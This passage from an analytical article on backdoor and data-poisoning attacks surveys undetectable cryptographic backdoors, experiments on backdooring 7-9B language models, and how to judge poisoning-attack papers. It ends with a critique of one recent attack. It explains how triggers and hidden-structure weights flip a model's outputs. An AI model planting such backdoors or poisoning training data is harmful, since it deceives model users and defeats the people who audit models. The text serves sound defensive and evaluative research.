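for many random vectors gᵢ. Training adjusts only the output weights that combine these values. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but has a hidden structure. Adding the secret key to x shifts every product gᵢ·x by almost exactly one half, apart from whole numbers, which make no difference to the cosine. A value of cos(2π · 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π · 0.6) = −0.81. Since every hidden value changes sign, so does their weighted sum, and the classifier's answer flips.

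Telling these vectors from honestly generated ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which are also the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. If those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. But anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key.

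A data poisoner can use neither construction, because they cannot attach a signature checker to the victim's network or choose the gᵢ. The victim draws the gᵢ at random, and poisoned data would affect only the output weights. A customer who hires an outside trainer could block the second construction by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the trainer used them. The proof covers only networks whose random first layer is never trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if all layers were trained.

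They suspect that data poisoning would be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures. This is weak evidence, because a detector that works against some attacks may fail against others, and Qi and colleagues built their attacks to defeat such detectors. Kaneko (2026) offers a proof of a narrower claim in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the attacker's secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. If the backdoor works, the victim's training procedure has learned the rule from those labeled examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Making the rule too hard to learn would not help the attacker, because the victim model could not learn it either.

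Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy case, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models told triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the remainder of the sum after division by 1,024 determined whether the sequence was a trigger. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new sequences, although the attacker's had memorized most of their training examples.

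The proof assumes the defender has labeled examples of triggers, but obtaining these is often the hardest part. Kaneko tried to generate them with an existing search method for triggers made of several strings. The method worked well for one or two strings, needed more examples for three to eight, and mostly failed for ten. It also had the advantage of being given the output that the backdoor produces.

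Reconstructing a trigger rule from examples is a different task from discovering that a model has a backdoor. The proof also assumes that the poisoned and attacked inputs come from the same distribution, and it excludes poison optimized against a secret key. It does not cover Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, because they use weaker triggers in training than at test time and leave correct labels on some triggered images. Neither proof shows whether a defender can always find the backdoor in such attacks.

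## How to check the experiments behind a claimed attack

Claims about how well an ordinary poisoning attack works, or how hard it is to detect, rest on experiments rather than proofs. If a paper reports that an attack succeeds 90% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned and goes unnoticed, a reader can check, in this order, whether the attack works outside the paper's own setup, whether the errors would have occurred without the poison, how much of the result could be due to chance, what the attacker was allowed to change, and whether anyone looked for the attack with tools that could have found it.

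### Does the attack work outside the authors' setup?

An attack may depend on details that its inventors never varied, such as an outdated network or an unusual way of training it. In a 2021 paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four attacks in nearly their original settings, then changed one part of the setup at a time. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger. The other two plant backdoors. They are the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues and a hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned images resemble triggered images in feature space but do not show the trigger. Each figure is the success rate in about 100 trials.

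| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Ordinary training with data augmentation | 51% | 19% or 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim model | 4% | 88% (as in the original) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Feature extractor pre-trained on other data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
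| Architecture the attacker has not seen | 4% | 16% | 86% (as in the original) | 2% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |

The main text gives 19.09% for the convex polytope attack under ordinary training, and the appendix gives 12%. The 12% is probably correct, because it matches its stated margin of error and a hundred yes-or-no trials cannot produce 19.09%. Either figure is a large drop from 88%.

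Test conditions can be far from normal practice, as they were in the original setup for feature collision. The victim was a small AlexNet that classified only 74% of ordinary test images correctly. It had already been trained on all of CIFAR-10 and was then trained for 20 more passes on the same images with the poison added. A real attacker would rarely be able to insert poison only for the last few passes.

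"Ordinary training" in the table combines several changes: random crops and flips, normalized pixel values and, for the two triggerless attacks, a switch from the Adam optimizer to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which was then the usual choice for such networks. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments with the other changes in place, switching from Adam to SGD lowered the convex polytope attack's success rate from 37% to 12% but raised feature collision's from 42% to 51%. Their conclusion that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison is therefore supported only for the convex polytope attack.

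The 1% for the clean-label backdoor comes from a re-test that put the trigger in a single corner, so it shows only that the basic version is fragile. Turner and colleagues' version with a copy of the trigger in every corner might have survived.

Schwarzschild and colleagues set up a benchmark to compare attacks under equal conditions. In its CIFAR-10 fine-tuning test, the victim trains a new last layer on 2,500 images. The attacker may alter 25 of them, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker had the victim's feature extractor, and in 8.5% when the victim used one of two other architectures. On Tiny-ImageNet, the corresponding rates were 100% and 10.5%. A paper that reported only the first rate in each pair would give readers almost no evidence about black-box poisoning.

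These low black-box rates apply to an attacker with a single surrogate model. In a further test, the attacker could alter 250 of the 2,500 images, and feature collision succeeded against unseen victim models 17% of the time with one surrogate and 69% with several. Poisoning 10% of the images is a lot, and the 69% is good evidence of transfer only if no surrogate shared an architecture with the victims. Still, a test with one surrogate can underestimate an attacker who has several.

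Newer re-tests suggest that simple triggers carry over to other architectures more easily than most of these attacks do. In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues compared attacks on a ResNet18, a VGG16 and a small vision transformer, poisoning up to 5% of CIFAR-10. The BadNets patch and Narcissus succeeded 100% of the time on all three models, and a blended image succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. WaNet and BppAttack mostly failed on the transformer, but its clean accuracy was only about 81%, compared with 95% for the ResNet18, so the result might differ for a better-trained transformer.

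Changing the dataset can affect an attack's success rate more than changing the architecture. With 0.3% of the training set poisoned and a ResNet18 as the victim, Narcissus succeeded 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so the attacker altered 150 images in both.

An attack paper has to test the kind of training that its claimed victim uses, because training affects whether even a plain patch works. *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (Abad et al., 2023) found that a patch almost never worked on a pre-trained AlexNet when the victim trained only the last layer. The backdoor began to work when the victim retrained more layers, and the study concludes that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. That conclusion rests largely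 on one architecture, and it does not apply to every kind of poison. In the 2021 benchmark, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 2% against victims trained from scratch.

### Would the error have happened without the poison?

Even an unpoisoned network makes mistakes, and some of them will match the attacker's goal by chance. A network with 94% clean accuracy misclassifies 6% of images, spread over nine wrong classes, so it assigns about 0.7% of images to any particular wrong class. In the benchmark's test of CIFAR-10 victims trained from scratch, five of the six attacks had success rates between 0.7% and 2.7%. Ordinary errors alone would produce the lowest of these rates.

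A clean model is more likely to give the attacker's chosen answer when the target is a difficult image. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* trained 100 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly during training. It then picked the 50 most reliably recognized images and the 50 least reliably recognized from each class, and paired each image with all nine wrong classes. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs, or 12.6%, a clean model already gave the attacker's chosen answer. The paper excluded these pairs from part of its analysis because they would have counted as successful attacks without any poison. The share would be lower for randomly chosen images, since half of these were picked for being hard to recognize.

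In one example, attacks on a picture of a car succeeded in 98.6% of trials, but clean networks recognized that picture only 3% of the time. Attacks on a picture of another car, which clean networks recognized 99.9% of the time, succeeded in 22.2% of trials. The 98.6% success rate is weak evidence that the attack works, because the networks almost always got that picture wrong without it.

For a backdoor, the corresponding check is to run triggered test images through an unpoisoned network, again leaving out images that really belong to the attacker's target class. The 2023 trigger study measures success on a test set in which every image carries the trigger. Failed attacks often scored about 10% on its two ten-class datasets and about 0% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Images of the target class may explain this difference, since they make up 10% of the ten-class test sets but only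 0.5% of the Tiny-ImageNet test set.

### Are there enough trials?

Suppose an attack succeeds in a share p of N independent trials. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts this share, is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

For a success rate of 70%, ten trials give √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or 14.5 percentage points. A hundred trials give 4.6 points.

| Result | Standard error | Range of true rates compatible with it (95% interval) |
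|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 14.5 points | 35% to 93% |
| 70 of 100 | 4.6 points | 60% to 79% |

Seven successes in ten trials could come from an attack that usually fails or from one that almost always works. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original papers used 30 trials per experiment for feature collision and 50 for convex polytope, always on the same pre-trained models. The hidden-trigger paper included only ten trials with random pairs of classes on CIFAR-10.

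Comparing two attacks takes more trials than measuring one. If one attack succeeds in 70 of 100 trials and another in 80 of 100, the difference has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance. Distinguishing 70% from 75% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,250 trials of each attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues remove some of this noise by giving every attack the same randomly chosen targets, so that no attack gets easier images by luck.

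The same arithmetic applies to their own conclusions. They write that success rates change dramatically with the pair of classes. In their test, feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials on the pair from the original paper and 92% on random pairs, while convex polytope succeeded in 83% and 88%. The gap for convex polytope is about one standard error. Both attacks also did better on random pairs, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the inventors had picked easy classes. Using random pairs is good practice, but these figures are weak evidence that the original choice made the attacks look stronger.

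The formula assumes the trials are independent, but in poisoning experiments they often are not. Suppose an experimenter attacks 10 images and trains 10 victims for each. If an attack on a given image either always works or never does, the 100 trials give only as much information as 10, and the standard error is 14.5 points again.

An attack's success rate can vary widely from one target to another. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tested gradient matching on 100 airplane images, with each of the nine wrong classes as the goal, and trained eight victim models for each combination of image and class. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the combinations succeeded in all eight trials, while 17.4% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them. Eight successes don't prove that an attack always works, since one with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all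 eight trials 43% of the time. Even so, the average describes few of the individual targets well.

The researchers recommend testing attacks on the images that clean networks recognize most reliably. For airplanes, the success rate was 47.3% on the 50 most reliably recognized images and 93.8% on the 50 least reliably recognized. This measure separates the extremes well but ranks ordinary images poorly. Across 200 random airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, and on Tiny-ImageNet it did not consistently predict success. A paper can avoid depending on any such measure by reporting how the success rate is distributed over targets, along with the average.

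Success rates in backdoor papers can also seem more precise than they are. If an experimenter adds a trigger to 9,000 test images and 70% of them fool the network, the standard error is only half a percentage point. But that error applies to one trained network, and training another on the same poisoned data may give a very different rate. Abad and colleagues' 2025 review of backdoor defenses reports ten runs of each defense on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned using BadNets. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them.

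An attack's success rate can also change from one pass through the data to the next. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) warns that an attack may look successful only because training stopped at a favorable moment. It studies systems in which several organizations hold different data about the same cases and train a model together, and one attack's success rate there varied considerably between passes. In any poisoning experiment, researchers should either decide in advance when training ends or show the success rate over time, and they should repeat the training with different random starting weights.

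Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, does not replace these repetitions. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used one fixed seed so that others could reproduce their results. Anyone who reruns the program should get about the same numbers, but they can't tell from one seed how much the results would change with another.

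### Is the budget stated in a way that allows comparison?

A poisoning rate of 1% can mean 5 images or 500, depending on the size of the training set. When Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the training set but kept the rate at 1%, some attacks became more effective and others less effective.

| Poisoned images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
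|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

With 500 images, convex polytope is by far the best attack in this table and the clean-label backdoor is the worst, but the order reverses with 50,000 images. Some of this is probably due to differences in how the victim networks are trained. The clean-label backdoor attacks a network trained from scratch, which cannot learn much from 500 images. Readers can't see these differences if a paper gives only the rate.

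An experiment should also use no more poisoned images than an attacker could plausibly supply. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names, Schwarzschild and colleagues looked up the first 100 results on Google Images and counted how many came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). An attacker who controls one website might therefore be able to supply about a tenth of the images in a class collected this way. In a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes, a tenth of one class is 0.01% of the images, far below the rates in most attack papers.

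In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) similarly criticize attacks that require control over the entire training set. They accept that such attacks can be interesting in theory but consider them impractical where an attacker is likely to control only a few examples.

#### Patch size, color and position

For a patch trigger, the budget includes the size of the patch as well as the number of images. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two attacks with patches of three sizes.

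| Attack | 3 by 3 pixels | 5 by 5 pixels | 8 by 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 20% | 33% | 69% |

The original papers used a 3-by-3 patch for the clean-label attack and an 8-by-8 patch for the hidden-trigger attack. The gap between the two attacks is 17 percentage points with these published settings, but 66 points when both use a 3-by-3 patch.

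A comparison of two attacks reveals little about the methods unless both use the same patch or several randomly chosen ones. Even patches of equal size can give very different results. The clean-label attack's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when it used the other attack's pattern, shrunk to 3 by 3 pixels.

The 2023 trigger study examined these choices systematically. Its attacker adds a square to some images and changes their labels, without knowing the victim's training algorithm or model. The study varied the square's size, color and position and the poisoning rate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. It used four pre-trained networks as victims and, for most of them, retrained little more than the last layer. Including two other attacks and five repetitions of every setting, the study trained more than 11,000 poisoned networks.

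The square's width was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 1% poison, a black square in the corner succeeded against a ResNet about 40% of the time at 6% and more than 90% of the time at 8%. The 8% square covers only 0.64% of the image's area, so a paper that gives the size as a percentage has to specify whether it means width or area.

The study concludes that the square's size matters more than the poisoning rate. That is fair for the range it tested, in which both the square's area and the poisoning rate increased fourfold. Large squares worked almost regardless of the rate, while small ones often depended on it. The study tested squares on networks with mostly frozen layers, and the researchers say the result may not hold for other kinds of trigger.

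No position or color was best everywhere. On Tiny-ImageNet, squares worked in the middle but mostly failed in the corners. On MNIST, a black square in a corner did little because the corners are already black. Against GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, with the smallest square and 0.5% poison, the reported success rate was 10% for a black square in the top right and almost 90% for a white square in the bottom left. Color is the more likely explanation, since the study found little difference between corners for small squares, but a better test would have changed only the color.

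An attacker who has tried dozens of patches can report only the best one. Since the choice of patch can change the result by tens of percentage points, a paper should disclose how many patches its authors tried and whether they chose the patch using the final test data.

#### The pixel bound

Attacks that hide their changes should also be compared under the same perturbation bound. Feature collision had a success rate of 92% with only a penalty on large changes and no fixed bound, the setting in which a cat became unrecognizable. With a bound of 8 out of 255, its success rate was 7%. The 92% was therefore measured on images that a labeler might reject, even though the attack is called clean-label. Convex polytope's success rate fell by only eight percentage points under the same bound, although its original poison images were visibly noisy.

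The convex polytope paper also compared the two attacks under different rules, using a fixed bound for its own attack and a penalty for feature collision. Neither rule is wrong, but they allow different changes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the rule.

Hidden triggers often require poisoning more of the training data. With 2% of the data poisoned, the square trigger in the 2023 study succeeded up to 99% of the time, while WaNet reached at most 59%. Another attack, SSBA, hides a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and it reached 90%. With 0.5% poisoned, the highest rates for WaNet and SSBA were 12% and 50%. A paper that compares a visible trigger at 0.5% with an invisible one at 10% lets the second attacker poison 20 times as much of the data.

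### Did anyone test whether the attack goes unnoticed?

Some papers call an attack stealthy because clean accuracy hardly changes. Khan and Abusaqer poisoned 5% to 20% of the training data with a white 3-by-3 square in the corner of MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. The attack succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time. Clean accuracy usually stayed close to normal, and they describe the attack as comparatively stealthy.

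Khan and Abusaqer's evidence shows that ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal the backdoor, but not that the attack would get past someone who looked at the data. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, 5% of 8,000 images, 400 images have the same white square and the same label, and a simple count of repeated pixels would find them. The experiments included no detector or human inspection, and they attacked linear classifiers and random forests rather than deep networks. Khan and Abusaqer state these limits and offer the work as an accessible baseline. The paper appeared five years after the 2021 benchmark and cites it, which suggests that these problems persist even when researchers know about them.

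#### How well-tested the defenses are

Other papers test the attack against published defenses and report that it got past them. The strength of this evidence depends on the defenses. In a 2025 review, Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers proposing backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025.

- More than 73% evaluated their defense on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In its conclusion, the review changes this to "only on" these datasets, which is a stronger claim. ImageNet-1K, with over a million images, appeared in about 20% of the papers.
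- BadNets and blended images, both from 2017, were the most common test attacks. Few papers included recent attacks, and most neglected clean-label poison.
- About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and tries to get around it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. The review's introduction says that such tests almost never happen, which contradicts its own count.
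- Only 9 of the 183 measured how well the test attacks were hidden.

In these counts, a paper can qualify as having considered an adaptive attacker even if the attacker was weak. Cinà and colleagues complained in 2022 that researchers had tried few adaptive attacks, so nobody knew the limits of the existing defenses. One easy adaptive attack they describe is to add the trigger to some images but keep their correct labels, which makes it harder for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger.

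Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests of 15 defenses against five attacks, using four architectures and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The nearly 2,800 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time. The following averages are for CIFAR-100 at a 1% poisoning rate.

| Defense | When it acts | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | After training | 74% | 82% |
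| Spectral signatures | During training | 64% | 58% |
| NAD | After training | 33% | 65% |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 18% | 55% |
| Metasift | Before training | 23% | 12% |
| AIBD | After training | 0.1% | 3% |

AIBD stopped almost all the attacks, but it left the network nearly useless. The network's clean accuracy was just as low when the data contained no poison. BadExpert kept the network accurate but let most attacks through. A paper that reported only the attack success rate would make AIBD look like the best of the six.

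Defenses that worked on one dataset did not reliably work on another. On MNIST, NAD and a defense called PDB kept the attacks' success rate at roughly 10% to 18% with little loss of accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift worked. It cut the success rate to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift had ruined the networks. The other defenses tested on ImageNet-1K failed to stop the attacks, destroyed the network's accuracy or did not finish. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings and admit that tuning would probably have improved several of them, so the results apply only to the defenses without tuning.

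#### Why evading a defense proves little

These results weaken the usual argument that an attack is stealthy because it evades a defense. If a new attack evades a defense whose inventors tested it only with BadNets patches on CIFAR-10, the attack may be well hidden, or the defense may not work on the new dataset, architecture or poisoning rate. In the second case, an ordinary patch would have evaded the defense too.

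Some real defenses fail even against simple triggers. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, BadNets still succeeded 93.8% of the time against a defense that clusters compatible training data. In the 2023 trigger study, Neural Cleanse detected a plainly visible green square in the middle of the image on ResNet and AlexNet but missed it on VGG. A researcher who tested a new trigger only on VGG could report that it evaded Neural Cleanse, even though the green square did too.

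A test of whether a new attack evades a defense should also include a well-known, conspicuous attack, such as BadNets, run against the same defense in the same setup. If the defense flags nine of ten networks with a BadNets backdoor but only one of ten with the new one, the new attack is harder for that defense to detect. If it flags only two of the ten BadNets networks and one of the ten with the new attack, the defense misses most backdoors in this setup, so the result isn't evidence that the new attack is better hidden. The test also needs clean networks, because without them a detector that flags every network would look excellent.

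Small samples are a problem here too. If a detector misses all ten poisoned networks, its true detection rate could still be as high as about 26%, because a detector with that rate would miss all ten about 5% of the time. A detection test also needs backdoors that work. In Abad and colleagues' detection tests, two attacks had low success rates on MNIST, so those networks contained little for a detector to find.

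The defender in such a test should also know about the attack. Once a paper is public, a defender can read it and adjust, so testing against defenses that predate the attack is only a minimum. Retraining a detector on the attack's own trigger, as Zeng and colleagues did, can show whether the attack remains hidden after publication.

An attack also has to survive ordinary changes to the network, such as fine-tuning. The 2023 study fine-tuned its poisoned networks for a tenth of the original training time, without targeting any particular backdoor, and the success rates of WaNet and SSBA fell sharply. Both attacks use triggers that are hard for people to see in an image, but a victim might remove the backdoors without noticing them.

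### What the attack's authors can reply

One reply is that a first paper only has to show that something is possible. When Zhu and colleagues presented the convex polytope attack in 2019, researchers had demonstrated clean-label attacks on particular images only for attackers who knew everything about the victim model. Showing that poison could work on an unknown network was a real advance, even if the attack did not work on every network. Schwarzschild and colleagues agree that such proofs of concept are valuable.

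The reply is sound if the paper claims only that the attack is possible. A few successes are enough to show that, provided that clean networks do not make the same errors. The reply is no longer enough if the abstract calls the attack a practical threat, ranks it above other attacks, or says that defenses cannot find it. Those claims are about how the attack performs in general, so a reader can ask for tests of each one.

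Another reply is that every trial requires training a network, which is a real constraint. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe their 100 trials as a compromise, and for networks trained from scratch on Tiny-ImageNet they ran only 25. In that setting, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%, each with a standard error of more than 9 percentage points. The 12-point gap is smaller than its standard error of 13.6 points, although their table shows the higher figure in bold.

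*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that generate both text and images, does not report error bars or other information about statistical significance. In a checklist attached to the paper, the researchers explain that repeating all the poisoning experiments would take too many resources. They also note that they tested 1,000 generated prompts or image-text pairs and saw similar trends across architectures and scenarios.

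Testing a thousand outputs measures one trained model precisely, but it cannot show how a second model trained on the same poison would behave. Consistent trends across several architectures are better evidence, since each architecture involves a new training run. Researchers with a limited budget can also repeat only the main result, or use each training run for a different target instead of spending several on the same one. They cannot treat a small difference between two single runs as a finding. The linear classifiers in Khan and Abusaqer's study train quickly, so a limited budget is no excuse for not trying other seeds.

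The most serious reply is that an attacker may need only one success. An attack with a black-box success rate of 8.5% sounds weak, but if someone can try it on ten victims and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

A low average is therefore no reason for a defender to ignore an attack. The easiest target may matter more than the average one to a company that has to protect thousands of images, accounts or programs.

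How much repeated attempts help depends on whether they are independent and whether the attacker can choose the target. In the tests on airplanes, some combinations of image and class succeeded in every trial and others rarely did. An attacker who would accept any misclassified airplane can look for an easy combination, but one who needs a particular image misclassified may be stuck with a hard one. Repeating a similar attack on a hard image raises the chance of success much less than the formula implies. Each failed attempt also leaves altered images in a dataset where an auditor may find them.

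The same consideration changes which results a paper should report. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* recommends using the hardest images for judging an attack's strength and the easiest for deciding what to protect first. An average over random images suits neither purpose, and an average over hand-picked images is even harder to interpret.

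## A worked assessment of one recent attack

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced the backdoor attack Eminence in *The Eminence in Shadow*, which they posted in December 2025 and presented at KDD 2026, a data mining conference. They describe Eminence as a black-box attack with a barely visible trigger and a success rate of at least 90%, even when the attacker poisons only 0.01% of the training data.

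### What the attacker sees and changes

"Black-box" here allows the attacker to use a surrogate model. In every setting, the attacker has a trained surrogate and some surrogate images, adds a few poisoned images to the training data, and has no control over training. The threat model includes no queries.

In the white-box setting, the surrogate has the same architecture as the victim, and the surrogate images come from the same distribution as the victim's. The attacker still lacks the victim's weights, so even this setting is black-box in the broad sense. In the gray-box setting, the architectures differ. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no direct knowledge of the victim's task, model or data and relies on public or synthetic images. That can't be entirely true, because the attacker must know at least one of the victim's classes to supply a labeled image.

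Feng and colleagues do not name the surrogate images they used in the black-box tests, and describe only a different architecture. But when the victim is a transformer, the gray-box and black-box attackers both use a ResNet-34, so the two settings must differ in the images. The black-box images may resemble those used in ShadowPrint, an earlier attack by the same group. In *Poison in the Well*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ShadowPrint to attack CIFAR-10 victims with a surrogate and images from CIFAR-100, and succeeded 91.3% and 85.9% of the time on two architectures. If Eminence's attacker does the same, it has not seen the victim's images but has many similar ones.

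The attacker also needs to see far more images than it alters. Eminence succeeded 89.9% to 92.5% of the time when the surrogate images amounted to 5% of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), and at least 99.5% of the time when they amounted to 15% to 20%.

### How the trigger works

The attacker blends one pattern k into every image with a weight α, as Chen and colleagues did with the Hello Kitty cartoon, but computes k instead of choosing a ready-made picture. Keeping the surrogate's weights fixed, the attacker looks for the pattern that brings the triggered images x′ of all classes close together in feature space:

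minimize over k: the average of ‖φ(x′ᵢ) − φ(x′ⱼ)‖ over pairs of images, with no entry of k larger than δ

Suppose a truck image has the features (10, 0) and a frog image has the features (0, 10), so they are 14.1 apart. If the pattern moves them to (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), the distance falls to 1.4, and both images lie near the boundary between the two classes.

Few clean images have features in this region, so a handful of poisoned images labeled "bird" can make the model give that label to the whole region, and therefore to every triggered image. For the same reason, clean accuracy should hardly drop. The poison can be dirty-label or clean-label. Unlike Narcissus, the attack does not use the target class to compute the pattern.

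However, nothing in this calculation keeps the images near a boundary. If the pattern moved both images to (10, 0), the distance between them would be zero, which is even better for the attacker's objective, and the network would classify both as trucks. Feng and colleagues argue that mixing the classes in each batch prevents this, but the objective depends only on the distances between triggered images. Their proof that the images end up near the boundary assumes that the center of the group lies roughly midway between every pair of classes. That assumption is most of what the proof is meant to show, and they report no measurements of it.

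### What the guarantee assumes

Another proof concerns the number of poisoned images, n. It limits the probability that the attack fails to

e^(−cn), where c = μ²/(8B²)

Here μ is the average amount by which one poisoned image raises the margin of the target class, and B is the most that one image can change it. Since μ cannot exceed B, c is at most 1/8. With five poisoned images, the guaranteed success rate is therefore at most 1 − e^(−5/8), or about 46%. A guarantee of 90% would take at least 19 images. A measured rate of 99% is compatible with the bound, which is only a minimum, but the bound doesn't explain why the rate is so high.

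The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. A deep network's loss does not have this shape, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. They further assume that each poisoned image affects the weights independently, although they all carry the same pattern, and that the average effect favors the attacker. In their introduction, they report that five to ten poisoned images are enough to exceed 95%, but they do not plot success against the number of images in their evaluation.

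### Fifty images or five?

Feng and colleagues give a poisoning rate below 0.1% in the abstract of the online listing, which means fewer than 50 of 50,000 images. In the abstract of the full paper, they give at most 0.01%, or 5 images. The lower figure matches the experiments, which all use 0.01% unless otherwise stated, and no reported result is for 0.1%. The feature list of the published code, NESA-Lab's *Eminence*, also gives a rate below 0.1%, but the code's example sets it to 0.0001, which is 0.01%.

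The results therefore come from attacks that used 5 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 10 on the larger Tiny-ImageNet. One person could easily supply that many. An auditor who checked 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images would have a 90% chance of missing all five poisoned ones.

Feng and colleagues contrast their poisoning rate with the 1% or more that they say earlier attacks typically need, but six of the nine earlier attacks in their overview need less than 1%. The overview also lists 7% as the minimum rate for BadNets to exceed 90% success. That is far too high for CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues later needed only 20 poisoned images.

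### The results

The tests cover three datasets, three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG13) and three transformers (ViT, SimpleViT and CCT). With three levels of knowledge and two kinds of labeling, there are 108 combinations. The ranges below are for the black-box setting.

| Dataset | Victim models | Attack success rate | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
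| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 99.0% to 100% | −1.9 to −0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformers | 88.1% to 96.6% | −1.1 to +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 99.8% to 100% | −3.6 to −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Transformers | 87.4% to 96.3% | −0.4 to +0.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Convolutional | 100% | −5.1 to −2.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Transformers | 90.7% to 99.6% | −0.9 to −0.2 |

Only two of the 108 success rates are below 90%. The transfer to transformers is especially impressive because the attacker computed the pattern on a convolutional network.

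The claim that clean accuracy falls by less than 0.5% does not fit these results. In the white-box setting, one ResNet-34 lost 7.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet, and it is hard to see how ten images could do so much damage. In the ShadowPrint tests, a ResNet-18 on the same dataset lost about five points whether the attacker poisoned 0.01% or 0.05% of the data. The unpoisoned networks may have been more accurate for an unrelated reason, such as a different training schedule. If so, the attack harms accuracy less than the table suggests, but the comparison is unsound.

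At least ten of Feng and colleagues' 18 gray-box results for convolutional networks match ShadowPrint's to the last published digit, in both success rate and change in accuracy. The two attacks use the same blending formula but measure distance between features differently, so separate training runs would be unlikely to agree this often. A reviewer should ask whether the two papers share training runs, since Feng and colleagues do not explain the matches. They also leave ShadowPrint out of their comparison with earlier attacks, although it already worked at a poisoning rate of 0.01%.

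In that comparison, Narcissus was the best earlier attack on CIFAR-10, with a success rate of 39.1%, while Eminence reached 99.0%. That matches Eminence's black-box, clean-label result, so Eminence apparently did not benefit from a surrogate similar to the victim model. Giving every attack the same budget is also fair, but five images are only a fifth of the number Narcissus used successfully in its own tests. The comparison therefore shows that Narcissus needs more images, not that it is a weak attack.

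### How visible the trigger is

The only evidence that the trigger is subtle is a side-by-side display of clean and poisoned images. Feng and colleagues report no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, no test with human viewers, and no values for δ or for the usual blending weight α.

The limit δ applies to the pattern, not to the change in the image, so it would not settle the question anyway. Suppose α is 0.2 and δ is 8 out of 255. A white pixel then falls from 255 to at most 0.8 × 255 + 0.2 × 8, or about 206, a change of at least 49. People may not notice if the whole image darkens evenly, but a reader who took δ for an ordinary perturbation bound would greatly underestimate the change.

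The success rate depends heavily on the pattern's weight. Eminence's success rate was modest at a weight of 0.05 and approached 100% at 0.2. ShadowPrint's success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 20.0% and 56.8% at 0.1, and at least 99.1% at 0.2. The near-perfect results may therefore depend on a pattern that makes up about a fifth of the image.

### Whether defenses find it

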